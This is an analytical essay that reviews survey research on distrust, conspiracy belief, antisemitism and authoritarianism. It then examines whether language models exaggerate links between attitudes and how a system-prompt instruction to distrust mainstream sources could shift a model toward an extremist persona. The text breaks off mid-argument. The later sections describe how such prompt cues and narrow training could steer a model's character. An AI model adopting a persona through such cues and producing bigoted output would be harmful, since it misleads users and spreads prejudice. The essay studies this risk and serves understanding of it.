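Hauschild, Berning and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic trust, mentalizing and extremist attitudes in a German community sample*, measured distrust (as epistemic mistrust), conspiracy mentality and antisemitism in the same 566 people. They also measured credulity, the tendency to believe unreliable sources too readily, and difficulty in understanding one's own and other people's mental states. Someone with this difficulty might, for example, take a friend's yawn as proof that the friend is bored with them, without considering that the friend might be tired.

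The raw correlations were:

| | Antisemitism | Conspiracy mentality | Support for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic mistrust | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Credulity | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Difficulty with mental states | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Conspiracy mentality | 0.47 | – | 0.19 |

The correlation between mistrust and antisemitism is about the same size as in Britain. If the two were linked only through conspiracy mentality, their correlation would be 0.15 (0.32 × 0.47), slightly more than the 0.13 that Hauschild and colleagues observed. So here too, conspiracy mentality can account for the whole link.

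Credulous people were almost as antisemitic as mistrustful ones, and many people were both (the two traits had a correlation of 0.52). A person can reject what doctors and newspapers tell them and still believe a stranger's video. These results make it harder to blame mistrust itself for antisemitism.

Hauschild and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which mistrust goes with difficulty in understanding mental states, which in turn goes with extremist attitudes. In their statistical model, mistrust was strongly associated with this difficulty (0.70), and the difficulty was weakly associated with antisemitism (0.18), giving an indirect association of 0.13 between mistrust and antisemitism. The indirect association was 0.24 for conspiracy mentality and 0.12 for support for violence. All three were statistically significant.

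The raw correlations fit this explanation less well. Mistrust correlated with the difficulty at 0.54, but the difficulty correlated with antisemitism at only 0.10. If mistrust were linked to antisemitism only through the difficulty, the two would correlate at about 0.05, less than half the observed figure. The statistical model allows for noise in the questionnaires, which may explain some of the gap. Hauschild and colleagues call the work exploratory and acknowledge that their one-time survey can't show cause and effect.

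Only two statements measured antisemitism, and one of them, that Jews determine the international financial markets, is itself a conspiracy claim. This probably raises the correlation of 0.47 between antisemitism and conspiracy mentality. The mistrust scale had three questions, and people's answers to them were not very consistent (0.60 on a measure where researchers usually want at least 0.70), so the true link between mistrust and antisemitism could be somewhat stronger than 0.13.

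The researchers excluded almost half of the 1,101 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Leaving out careless answers is sensible, but the remaining participants may differ from the public in other ways. Few of them held strongly extremist views, so the results may not apply to people who do.

### A hard case from Malaysia

The link from distrust to antisemitism through conspiracy belief seems to depend on the country. In *Social Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theories*, Swami (2012) studied belief in a Jewish conspiracy among ethnic Malays in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia has no established Jewish community, but the theory is part of its public life. The former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad frequently warned of Jewish world domination, and Malay translations of *Mein Kampf* are widely available.

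In the first of two surveys, 368 people rated twelve statements about Jews, such as that they were trying to set up a secret world government. The respondents also rated well-known conspiracy theories that did not mention Jews. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22. Belief in a Jewish conspiracy correlated even more weakly with political cynicism (0.09), a sense of political powerlessness (0.13) and negative attitudes towards authority (0.07).

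The second survey, of 314 other people, included political attitudes and prejudice against Malaysia's Chinese minority. These had much stronger correlations with belief in the Jewish conspiracy:

| Attitude | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sympathy for Israel | −0.52 |
| Racism towards Chinese people | 0.50 |
| Preference for social hierarchy | 0.37 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.33 |
| General conspiracy belief | 0.17 |

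General conspiracy belief was no longer a significant predictor once Swami controlled for the other attitudes. Swami suggests that talk of a Jewish plot lets people express resentment of the Chinese that they cannot safely voice openly. The correlation with anti-Chinese racism is consistent with this, although general hostility to outsiders would produce it too.

The correlation of −0.52 for Israel calls for some caution. The average sympathy score was 1.12 on a scale whose lowest point is 1, so nearly everybody gave the most hostile answers available, and the correlation depends heavily on the few people who did not. Swami also recruited participants in public places, so they may not represent Malays in general.

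Even so, it makes sense that the British pattern is weaker in Malaysia. Someone in Britain who believes in a Jewish world conspiracy has to reject what the government and most newspapers say. But Malaysian politicians and mainstream media have spread the theory themselves, so people there can pick it up by trusting them.

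## Are distrustful people more authoritarian?

Surveys in some countries find that distrustful people are slightly more authoritarian than other people, while surveys elsewhere find no difference. Psychologists usually measure authoritarianism as a combination of belief in obeying people in power, harshness, and traditionalism. Only obedience conflicts with distrust, since conspiracy theories mostly accuse people in power. This partly explains why distrustful people aren't less authoritarian overall.

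### What the scales measure

The first three statements below, one for each part of right-wing authoritarianism, come from the questionnaire used in *Individual‐Level Predictors of Conspiracy Mentality in Germany and Poland* (Farkhari, Schlipphak and Back, 2022). The last comes from *American Politics in Two Dimensions* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues).

| Attitude | Sample statement |
|---|---|
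| Authoritarian submission | "People should leave important decisions in society to their leaders." |
| Authoritarian aggression | "Troublemakers should be made to feel that they are not welcome in society." |
| Conventionalism | "Well-established behaviour should not be questioned." |
| Anti-establishment orientation | "Official government accounts of events cannot be trusted." |

A person can score high on right-wing authoritarianism without being obedient. Suppose a man gives the lowest rating, 1, to the questionnaire's three statements about submission to leaders and the highest, 5, to the other six. His average is about 3.7, half a standard deviation above the German average of 3.3.

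Anti-establishment orientation is hostility to the existing political order and its elites, on the left or the right. It conflicts with submitting to the present government, but not with wanting a harsher one. Someone may believe that parliament and the courts are corrupt and want a strong leader to get rid of them.

Left-wing authoritarianism is a newer and more disputed concept. It combines hostility to established hierarchies with a willingness to use coercion to replace them. The British research on antisemitism measured one part of it, anti-hierarchical aggression. None of the studies below measured left-wing authoritarianism, so they could easily have missed authoritarians on the left.

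### A weak link in Germany and none to speak of in Poland

Farkhari and colleagues surveyed 4,491 people in Germany and Poland, some online in 2018 and others by telephone in late 2020. They asked whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful, a question that comes close to measuring generalized distrust. In the table, a positive correlation means distrustful people tended to be more authoritarian.

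| Distrust and right-wing authoritarianism | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Poland | −0.08 | 0.06 |

Even at the strongest of these correlations, distrust predicts only about 3% of the variation in authoritarianism. A German in the more distrustful half of the 2020 sample had roughly a 55% chance of being in the more authoritarian half. In Poland, both correlations were close to zero, and their direction changed between the two surveys.

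Conspiracy belief could account for the whole link between distrust and antisemitism, but not for the link between distrust and authoritarianism in Germany. Conspiracy mentality there correlated with distrust at 0.25 and with authoritarianism at 0.20. If it were the only link between the two, they would correlate at about 0.05 (0.25 × 0.20), well below the observed figures. A more likely explanation is the belief that the social world is dangerous, which Farkhari and colleagues describe as closely linked to authoritarianism. People who expect strangers to harm them have reason both to distrust others and to want troublemakers punished.

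### Do authoritarians believe more conspiracy theories?

The same surveys show which parts of authoritarianism go with conspiracy mentality. These correlations combine the two years:

| Correlation with conspiracy mentality | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism overall | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Aggression | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Conventionalism | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Submission | 0.04 | −0.01 |

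People who wanted troublemakers punished and traditions kept were somewhat more conspiracy-minded. People who wanted to leave decisions to their leaders were not noticeably more or less so. Deferring to leaders therefore doesn't seem to protect people from conspiracy thinking, at least in these two countries.

In Croatia, Tonković, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Who Believes in COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories in Croatia?*, found that authoritarianism predicted belief in these theories only through low trust in science. They surveyed 1,060 adults in late summer 2020 and estimated a path from authoritarianism to trust in science, and another from trust in science to conspiracy belief. Someone one standard deviation above average in authoritarianism tended to be 0.27 standard deviations below average in trust in science. Each standard deviation of lost trust went with 0.58 standard deviations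 more conspiracy belief. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

−0.27 × −0.58 ≈ 0.16

The remaining direct association was 0.05 and not statistically significant. So among people who trusted science equally, the more authoritarian ones believed hardly any more of the theories. The order of the steps is an assumption, as it is in any one-time survey.

This survey measured something narrower than authoritarianism. Answers to the full six-statement scale were so inconsistent that Tonković and colleagues kept only the two statements about convention. One of them says that people must strictly obey God's laws on abortion, pornography and marriage. Scores on this pair correlated at 0.52 with the importance of religion, so the result is mostly about religious traditionalists. It doesn't cover submission, the part of authoritarianism that should conflict with distrust.

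The measures of trust in science and conspiracy belief also overlapped, because one of the theories was that scientists had created the virus in a laboratory. This probably makes the second path look stronger than it is. Still, the survey shows that the target of distrust matters. Traditionalists trusted science less than other people did but felt no more powerless in politics (a correlation of −0.01). People who felt powerless believed more of the theories (a correlation of 0.32).

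Leman and Cinnirella (2013), in *Beliefs in conspiracy theories and the need for cognitive closure*, reported no relation between authoritarianism and conspiracy belief, but the correlation among their 30 students at a London university was 0.28, larger than the 0.20 in Croatia. With so few participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.58, so the true relation could be absent or strong. The study also used a scale of authoritarian and rebellious attitudes instead of the usual one for right-wing authoritarianism. It therefore doesn't count against the larger surveys.

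### Which authority, and which conspiracy?

Some of the disagreement between studies is real. Leman and Cinnirella describe one earlier study in which authoritarians were more dismissive of conspiracy theories and another in which they were more receptive. The proposed explanation for the first result is that authoritarians see the government as legitimate and are reluctant to question its morals. This suggests the link between authoritarianism and conspiracy belief depends on whom a theory accuses. In Swami's Malaysian research, authoritarians were more likely to believe in a Jewish conspiracy but less likely to believe conspiracy theories in general.

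The surveys by Farkhari and colleagues offer a small test of this idea. The 2018 survey measured conspiracy mentality with four statements, two of which were about politicians or government agencies. The 2020 survey used only one, which blamed unnamed "influential groups". The correlation between submission and conspiracy mentality was 0.00 in Germany and −0.07 in Poland in 2018, and 0.07 and 0.05 in 2020. So obedient people were slightly more inclined to suspect a plot when the statement didn't blame the government. But the differences are small, and the surveys also differed in year, method and number of questions about submission.

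Another possibility is that authoritarians turn to conspiracy theories when their opponents govern. The right-wing populist party PiS was in power in Poland during both surveys, while the comparable German party, AfD, was in opposition. Farkhari and colleagues therefore predicted, and found, a weaker link between authoritarianism and conspiracy mentality in Poland than in Germany.

This explanation has several problems. The link between distrust and conspiracy mentality was also weaker in Poland (0.15, compared with 0.25 in Germany), so something may have weakened both links. Farkhari and colleagues suggest that distrustful people feel closer to a government that itself tells conspiracy stories. They also cite a study in which right-wing political orientation was more strongly linked to conspiracy mentality in Poland than in Germany, the opposite national difference.

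*Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* found that more conservative Americans tended to be more conspiracy-minded even after the 2016 elections gave Republicans control of the presidency and Congress, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.31. This also doesn't fit well with the idea that people are suspicious because their party is out of power.

*Conspiracy mentality and political orientation across 26 countries* (Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence, with answers from 104,253 people. Supporters of opposition parties were more conspiracy-minded than supporters of governing ones. PsyPost's *Conspiracy mentality associated with extreme left and right-wing beliefs across 26 countries* (2022) adds that being out of power made a difference almost only on the extreme right. Who governs therefore seems to matter, but it can't fully explain why people at both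 political extremes were more conspiracy-minded, because they remained so after the researchers allowed for it.

### Hostility to elites on the left and right

Imhoff and colleagues found that conspiracy mentality is lowest towards the middle of the political spectrum, higher on the extreme left and highest on the extreme right. It was especially strong among people who voted for traditional, nationalist and authoritarian parties. However, the effects were small and varied between countries, so a person's conspiracy mentality is a poor guide to their politics.

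Uscinski and colleagues argue that such attitudes shouldn't be placed on a single line from left to right. In 2019 they gave 2,000 US adults eight statements about conspiracies, corrupt elites and politics as a battle between good and evil. They also asked about party, ideology and feelings towards the two main parties. They then used factor analysis to find groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. The eight statements formed one group and the questions about left and right formed another. The correlation between the two was only 0.066, so it was almost impossible to predict someone's party from their hostility to elites.

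A second survey, of 2,023 adults in March 2020, found the same two groups. Respondents also rated politicians from 0 to 100. The predicted rating of Donald Trump rose from 35 among the least anti-establishment respondents to 50 among the most, and that of Bernie Sanders rose from 44 to 55. Ratings of Joe Biden didn't change significantly. Hostility to elites can therefore benefit a candidate of either side. Uscinski and colleagues suspect that politicians use rhetoric to draw people who feel it to their own side, but they admit that their evidence for this is only suggestive.

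Distrust of the media is a partial exception. The 2019 survey measured how strongly each orientation was associated with agreement with four further statements. The numbers below are regression coefficients, adjusted for the other orientation and for age, income, education and other background factors. A negative number in the last column means the left agreed more.

| Statement, in brief | Anti-establishment | Right-wing |
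|---|---|---|
| The richest one percent control government and the economy | 0.74 | −0.31 |
| A "deep state" operates secretly inside the government | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| I often disagree with conventional views | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Mainstream news is deliberately slanted to mislead us | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The statement about the news had by far the strongest link with the right. In the United States, then, accusing the media of slanting the news indicates a person's party as well as their hostility to elites. In the three-nation study, by contrast, distrust of the media was only weakly related to conspiracy mentality. The American statement is also more extreme than "the media are biased", because it alleges deliberate deception.

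Uscinski and colleagues' results show that hostility to elites has no fixed political direction. They didn't measure right-wing authoritarianism, which is different from being on the right, so their results don't rule out a link between hostility to elites and authoritarianism. Hostility to elites was associated with support for political violence (0.26), but being on the left or right was not (−0.03).

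The most committed Democrats and Republicans in the US scored lower on most of the measures of support for violence and three antisocial traits. This looks inconsistent with the U-shape that Imhoff and colleagues found, probably because the two studies captured different kinds of extremes. Strong Democrats and Republicans support establishment parties, whereas people at the extremes in countries with more parties often vote for anti-establishment ones.

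Some combinations of political views don't fit on a single left-right scale. PsyPost's *The exact political location where conspiracy theories thrive* (2026) describes a survey that looked at views on the economy and immigration separately. The article points to voters who want economic protection, usually a demand of the left, and oppose immigration, usually a position of the right. Right-wing populist parties appeal to these voters, but a questionnaire with one left-right question might place them in the centre.

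### Distrust and support for violence in Zurich

*Shattered Safety?* (Duindam, Hernandez-Pena and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,482 young people in Zurich from age 13 to 24. At five ages they reported on bullying, emotional distress and distrust of other people. At 24 they also answered questions about conspiracy mentality and violent extremist attitudes, for example whether violence is sometimes necessary to fight things that are very unjust. The study tests whether distrust is linked to one dangerous attitude besides conspiracy belief, but agreeing that violence is sometimes necessary doesn't make someone authoritarian. People who resist a dictatorship might agree too.

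At age 24, distrust correlated with conspiracy mentality (0.31) but not with violent extremist attitudes (−0.03). Conspiracy mentality and violent extremist attitudes were also almost unrelated (0.07). Earlier distrust predicted even conspiracy mentality poorly, with correlations of −0.04 for distrust at 13 and 0.15 for distrust at 20.

Duindam and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the participants into groups whose bullying, distress and distrust had followed similar courses over the years. The last two columns show how far each group was from the average at 24, in standard deviations:

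| Course from 13 to 24 | Share | Conspiracy mentality | Violent extremist attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 89% | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| High at first, then falling | 8% | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Rising | 3% | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The rising group scored about half a standard deviation above average on both outcomes. This is compatible with the lack of correlation between distrust and violent attitudes across all participants, for two reasons. The group made up only 3% of participants, so its pattern could easily disappear in the overall correlation. Its members also reported increasing bullying and distress, so they were unusual in more than their distrust.

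The group had only 44 members, so its averages are imprecise. For violent attitudes, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations above average, and the difference from the falling group was not statistically significant. Participants with more behaviour problems were more likely to drop out, so the real group may be larger. Duindam and colleagues warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

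Distrust is linked more reliably to conspiracy thinking than to authoritarianism. In Germany, distrust correlated with conspiracy mentality at 0.25 and with authoritarianism at no more than 0.17, and in Poland its correlation with authoritarianism was close to zero. Distrustful people also don't share a political direction. Conspiracy thinking leans somewhat to the right in many countries, but people hostile to elites can support politicians like Trump or Sanders, depending partly on who asks for their support.

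## Do language models learn which human attitudes go together?

Language models learn quite well which human attitudes go together, but most tests find that they exaggerate how closely. They might also exaggerate the links that surveys find between distrust, conspiracy belief and antisemitism. The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested other attitudes, such as opinions on guns, climate policy and religion.

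### Predicting one opinion from another

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) first asked 376 US adults to rate their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. Some opinions on quite different topics went together. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change tended to agree that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

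Ma and Powell then tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned these patterns. They did the following for every pair of statements:

1. They told the model that someone strongly disagreed with the first statement, and asked it to predict that person's answer to the second.
2. They repeated this with the other four possible answers to the first statement, up to "strongly agree".
3. They converted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5, and correlated the five answers in the prompts with the five predictions.

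This took 20,160 prompts and produced a correlation for each pair. These correlations correlated at 0.77 with the human ones, so GPT-4o's answers generally reflected which opinions went together and in which direction.

The model might have done this by matching words, since two statements against guns will obviously attract the same people. Ma and Powell therefore measured how similar in meaning the statements in each pair were, and repeated the comparison using only dissimilar pairs. The figure fell only slightly, to 0.72. This matters for the argument about distrust because "the media are biased" has little obvious similarity to a statement about Jews or strong leaders, so a model that relied on wording alone would have no basis for connecting them.

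The strength of the correlations is harder to interpret. The human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, mostly near the middle of that range, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. GPT-4o seems to have treated loose tendencies as almost fixed rules, but this method would produce much the same pattern even if the model understood people perfectly.

Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.3, and people's answers to both are equally spread out. Each extra point of agreement with the first statement then goes with 0.3 points more agreement with the second, on average. A perfect forecaster would predict these averages, but would have to round them to one of the five permitted answers:

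| Answer to the first statement | Average answer to the second | Best permitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4 |

The first and last columns correlate at 0.87, almost three times the human correlation of 0.3. Without rounding they would correlate at exactly 1, because the averages lie on a straight line. Real people's answers scatter widely around these averages, which lowers the human correlation, but the five predictions have no such scatter. Ma and Powell acknowledge that using only five predictions per pair is a limitation, and say that repeated sampling added little variability. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o has learned the direction of the links, but poor evidence of how strong the links are in the model.

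GPT-4o was also asked to predict the real participants' answers. Given a participant's answers to the eight most similar statements, it chose exactly the right answer 45.2% of the time, compared with 29.4% by chance and 49.6% for a statistical model trained on the survey itself. Both models were wrong more than half the time, which suggests that people's opinions don't determine one another tightly enough for much better predictions from this information.

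### Which beliefs can models predict best?

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa et al., 2025) tested how well nine small language models could predict whether a person would agree with later statements, given a personal profile, the person's earlier stances, both or neither. The data came from votes on Debate.org, a website where people argued about everything from the existence of God to whether bishops are more valuable than knights in chess. It covered 5,775 users and about 119,000 beliefs, from 2007 to 2018.

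The table shows the models' average scores as percentages. The scores give equal weight to "agree" and "disagree", so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Topic | Neither | Profile | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Science | 54.5 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
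| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

Malone and colleagues suggest that religious and political beliefs form coherent systems tied to social identity, while opinions about sport depend more on personal experience. That is plausible, but the profiles also listed each user's political and religious ideology. A profile that describes someone as agnostic largely answers a question about God, and the profiles contained nothing comparable about sport.

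The gains were also modest. A user's earlier stances, about 16 on average, raised the score for politics by less than seven points. A single opinion about the media should reveal much less about the rest of a person's politics, at least to models this small.

### Are simulated people too consistent?

Studies that use language models in place of survey respondents give a better measure of exaggeration. Researchers give a model the profile of a real person, ask it to answer the whole survey as that person, and repeat this for hundreds of people. They can then correlate the answers across simulated people as they would across real ones, which avoids the problem of having only five predictions.

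*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) did this with three recent models and three US surveys. Each profile gave a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows how strongly opinions on unrelated topics, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated among simulated people compared with real ones. A value of 1 would mean the correlations were as strong as in the human survey.

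| Survey | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy areas | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| General Social Survey | 2.36 | 3.23 | – |
| Federal spending | 1.58 | 2.04 | – |

When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.08, so chance can't explain these figures. Party also explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged are ideologically consistent, but the models made nearly everyone they simulated ideologically consistent.

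The General Social Survey is the most relevant of the three because its topics included confidence in institutions. If the same exaggeration applied to distrust of the media, the correlation between that distrust and conspiracy mentality would rise from 0.12 in the three-nation study to between 0.28 and 0.39. The correlation between distrust of the media and antisemitism, roughly estimated at 0.05, would rise to between 0.12 and 0.16, which is still weak. This is only an illustration, since the ratios are averages over many pairs of opinions and the survey questions didn't include either of these pairs.

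Bang and colleagues conclude that the problem does not lessen as models get larger, because GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme. But that model answered all the questions for each simulated person together, which may have encouraged consistency. *SimBench* (2025) found that more capable models simulate people better, with a correlation of 0.94 between simulation scores and scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. These findings are compatible, because *SimBench* measures whether a model reproduces the share of people who choose each answer. A model can get every share right and still overstate how strongly answers to different questions are correlated.

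Making the answers more random reduced the correlations but also made the answers less consistent. With such fixes, people simulated by one model switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions when asked twice, compared with 8% of real people after ten days. Bang and colleagues did better by telling the model how each person differed from their party on particular issues. These differences didn't carry over to topics that the prompt left out, which is some evidence against spillover. However, each prompt also stated the person's party, which was a strong cue to answer the other questions along party lines.

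Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested trust in science, an attitude closer to distrust of the media. They gave models the profiles of 1,571 people from three surveys in the United States and South Korea, and had the models predict whether each person would believe and share false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but 58% to 87% of the variation in the models' predictions. The models gave too much weight to attitudes and habits such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use, and almost none to information about whom people talked to.

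These figures probably overstate how predictable any single model is, because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before analysing them. Averaging removes random variation that the human answers still contain.

The exaggeration also appears outside politics. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and asked about their work. The models got the direction of the human relationships right, but their answers were too coherent. They also produced statistically significant indirect links on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. The link from distrust to antisemitism through conspiracy belief is also indirect, so a model could overstate it even if it had learned each step roughly correctly. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) also report that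 models often answer too consistently and alter the relationships between traits.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They asked a small model, Phi-3, to answer as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. The correlations between its answers barely resembled those in the World Values Survey (0.16, where two halves of the real data agreed at 0.999). Phi-3 is much less capable than the models that Bang and colleagues tested, so it may simply not have learned the pattern. Williams and colleagues also correlated the average answers of groups, which need not go together in the same way as the opinions of individuals.

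### Who writes about distrust?

A language model learns mostly from people who chose to write, whereas a good survey also includes people who have never written about politics. People who write about distrust are unlikely to be typical of distrustful people. Politically engaged people probably write more about politics than others do, and if Converse was right, their opinions are also more consistent.

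In *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews*, Wood and Douglas (2015) review their analysis of 2,174 comments about 9/11 conspiracy theories that they collected from four mainstream news websites in 2011. They found that 10.6% of the comments supporting a conspiracy theory expressed mistrust of society, institutions or particular people, compared with 1.4% of those defending the conventional account.

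Most conspiracist comments therefore expressed no mistrust. But a model that reads a mistrustful remark has to predict what the writer will say next, so the share of mistrustful comments that were conspiracist matters more. Wood and Douglas collected about twice as many conspiracist comments as conventional ones, although polls showed that most people in the West rejected these theories. About 94% of the mistrustful comments in their sample were conspiracist. If conspiracists had written only 10% of the comments, and each side had expressed mistrust as often as it did in this sample, the figure would have been 46%. A model could therefore learn a much stronger association between mistrust and conspiracism from these comments than from a representative sample, even if every writer was sincere.

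These comments came from arguments about conspiracy theories. A model's training text also includes a great deal of mistrustful writing that has nothing to do with secret plots, such as media criticism and complaints about banks, so the share across all the training text must be far below 94%.

People also leave things out when they write. Surveys have linked conspiracy belief to feeling powerless, yet only two of the 2,174 comments expressed powerlessness. Wood and Douglas suggest that writers hid the feeling because it would not help them persuade anyone. A model that learned only from these comments would not learn this link.

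Conspiracist comments mostly mentioned fairly ordinary theories, such as those about President Kennedy's assassination. Commenters who defended the conventional account were much more likely to bring up Bigfoot, alien abductions or shape-shifting reptiles. This supports Goedecke's point that a model can learn an association from a group's opponents.

Researchers also write about conspiracy believers. Choi and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo, a model whose developers publish that data, and found 187 passages relating misinformation to the kinds of information in the study's profiles. Trust in science was among the features that appeared often, usually with a clear positive or negative link to misinformation. A model may therefore have learned about distrustful people partly from descriptions of them. Choi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it doesn't show that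 these passages caused the exaggeration.

### Predicting a view without holding it

In the experiments above, researchers asked models to predict or imitate other people's answers, so accurate predictions don't show that a model holds the views it predicts. A model can correctly predict that a neo-Nazi will agree that Jews control the banks, and still reject the claim when a user asks whether it is true. It needs the same knowledge to recognise antisemitism in a post and explain what is wrong with it.

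Even when a model imitates a group convincingly, it may be reproducing what outsiders think of that group. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, ask whether a model playing a Republican answers as a Republican would, or as a Democrat imagines a Republican would. The two can differ a lot, since Americans tend to overestimate the other party's willingness to subvert democracy. Kang and colleagues found that earlier ways of giving a model a persona didn't reproduce such differences well, and that long, interview-style life stories worked better. A short instruction to distrust mainstream sources gives a model much less detail than a life story, so if it made the model imitate a distrustful person, the result might be closer to a caricature, and more bigoted than most distrustful people are.

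A model's own leanings can also distort its imitations. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real people with models instructed to mimic them, and found that the models often expressed more favourable views of both people and technology. Kang and colleagues argue that a pretrained model contains the voices of many authors, but that after post-training, a chat model often defaults to one cautious, professional and liberal voice. That default could make a chat model imitating a bigot sound milder than a real one.

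There is less evidence that models have coherent politics of their own. A 2024 study by Ceron and others, which Williams and colleagues cite, found that most models favoured particular policies but did not find enough evidence of a consistent worldview. So a model can exaggerate how consistent people's views are when it simulates them, even if its own are less consistent.

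## How could one instruction bring other attitudes with it?

Even if a model has learned which human attitudes go together, the argument works only if an instruction about sources also changes the model's answers on other topics. This could happen in at least four ways, and only the first requires the model to take on a different character.

| Mechanism | What the instruction changes | Expected result |
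|---|---|---|
| Inference about the speaker | The character the model writes as | New attitudes, even on questions that need no sources |
| Source substitution | The material behind the answers | Worse factual claims where mainstream and fringe sources disagree, and little change elsewhere |
| Matching the user | What the user seems to want to hear | Changes that depend on who seems to be asking |
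| Relaxed caution | How readily the model declines or softens an answer | More offensive answers of many kinds, especially when users ask for them |

### Inferring who is speaking

Text is easier to predict if you know something about its author. A forum post that opens by complaining about lying journalists will probably continue differently from one that opens by asking about tomato plants. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models sometimes form a rough, partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author whose text they are continuing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point about values and style, which tend to stay the same across everything a person writes.

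In Marks and colleagues' persona account, each training example makes characters who would give the answer it contains more probable and other characters less so. A distribution over possible Assistants remains after post-training, so whatever the model reads during use, including a system prompt, can shift that distribution again.

The account explains some otherwise odd results. After researchers trained one model to use archaic bird names, the model began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. A person who uses the old names is more likely to have lived when there were 38 states.

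### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how the same inference might work for distrust. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 90% of writers are ordinary people, 8% are media critics and 2% are extremists. Some phrase expressing distrust of the media appears in the writing of 2% of the ordinary people, 30% of the critics and 60% of the extremists. Multiplying each group's share by its rate of use, then dividing by the total of the products (0.054), gives the probability that someone who uses the phrase belongs to each group:

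| Writer | Share of all writers | Use the phrase | Product | Share of those who use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 0.018 | 33% |
| Media critic | 8% | 30% | 0.024 | 44% |
| Extremist | 2% | 60% | 0.012 | 22% |

The extremists' share has risen elevenfold, but the writer is still most likely to be a media critic.

We can now add a second phrase, which invites "politically incorrect" claims. If 5% of ordinary writers, 10% of critics and 50% of extremists use it, multiplying the earlier products by these rates gives 0.0009, 0.0024 and 0.006. The extremists' share is now 0.006 out of 0.0093, or about 65%.

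The second phrase makes such a difference because extremists are five times as likely as critics to use it, but only twice as likely to express distrust of the media. Even so, the second phrase alone would have raised the extremists' share to only 16%. If a prompt contained both phrases and the model began to write like an extremist, it would be wrong to attribute the change to either phrase alone.

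The example makes several assumptions:

- **The phrases are independent within each group.** In reality, critics who complain about the media may also be the ones who dislike political correctness. If 30% of the critics who used the first phrase also used the second, instead of 10%, the extremists' final share would be 43%.
- **There are only three kinds of writer.** Adding more harmless groups who complain about the media would lower the extremists' share.
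- **The phrase is the speaker's own.** A system prompt contains a developer's instructions to the model, which may reveal less about the model's character than a remark in the model's own voice would.

### How post-training changes the starting point

A 2% starting share of extremists might be reasonable for a pretrained model continuing web text. Post-training should make such characters much less probable. If it cuts that share a hundredfold, to 0.02%, the distrust phrase raises it to only 0.3%, and both phrases together raise it to 1.8%. The same prompt could therefore have a large effect on a model with light post-training and almost none on a model with thorough post-training.

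Besides the starting share, training can change how strongly a model reacts to each clue about its character. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of small open models before and after post-training. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers moved. The average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the pair. So a trained model can be less likely to start out as an extremist but react more strongly to each clue.

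The changes were also uneven. In one model, OLMo-3, training strengthened the effects of attributes in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effects of gender in all three tasks. Rewording the prompts also changed the pattern, so a result for one version of "distrust the media" may not hold for another.

### How strong would the correlation have to be?

Surveys don't report how often extremists use a given phrase, but they do report correlations. Suppose a model responds to the instruction by writing as someone in the most distrustful tenth of the population. If the scores on two attitudes jointly follow a normal distribution, the correlation between them determines how likely that person is to be in the top tenth on the second attitude as well:

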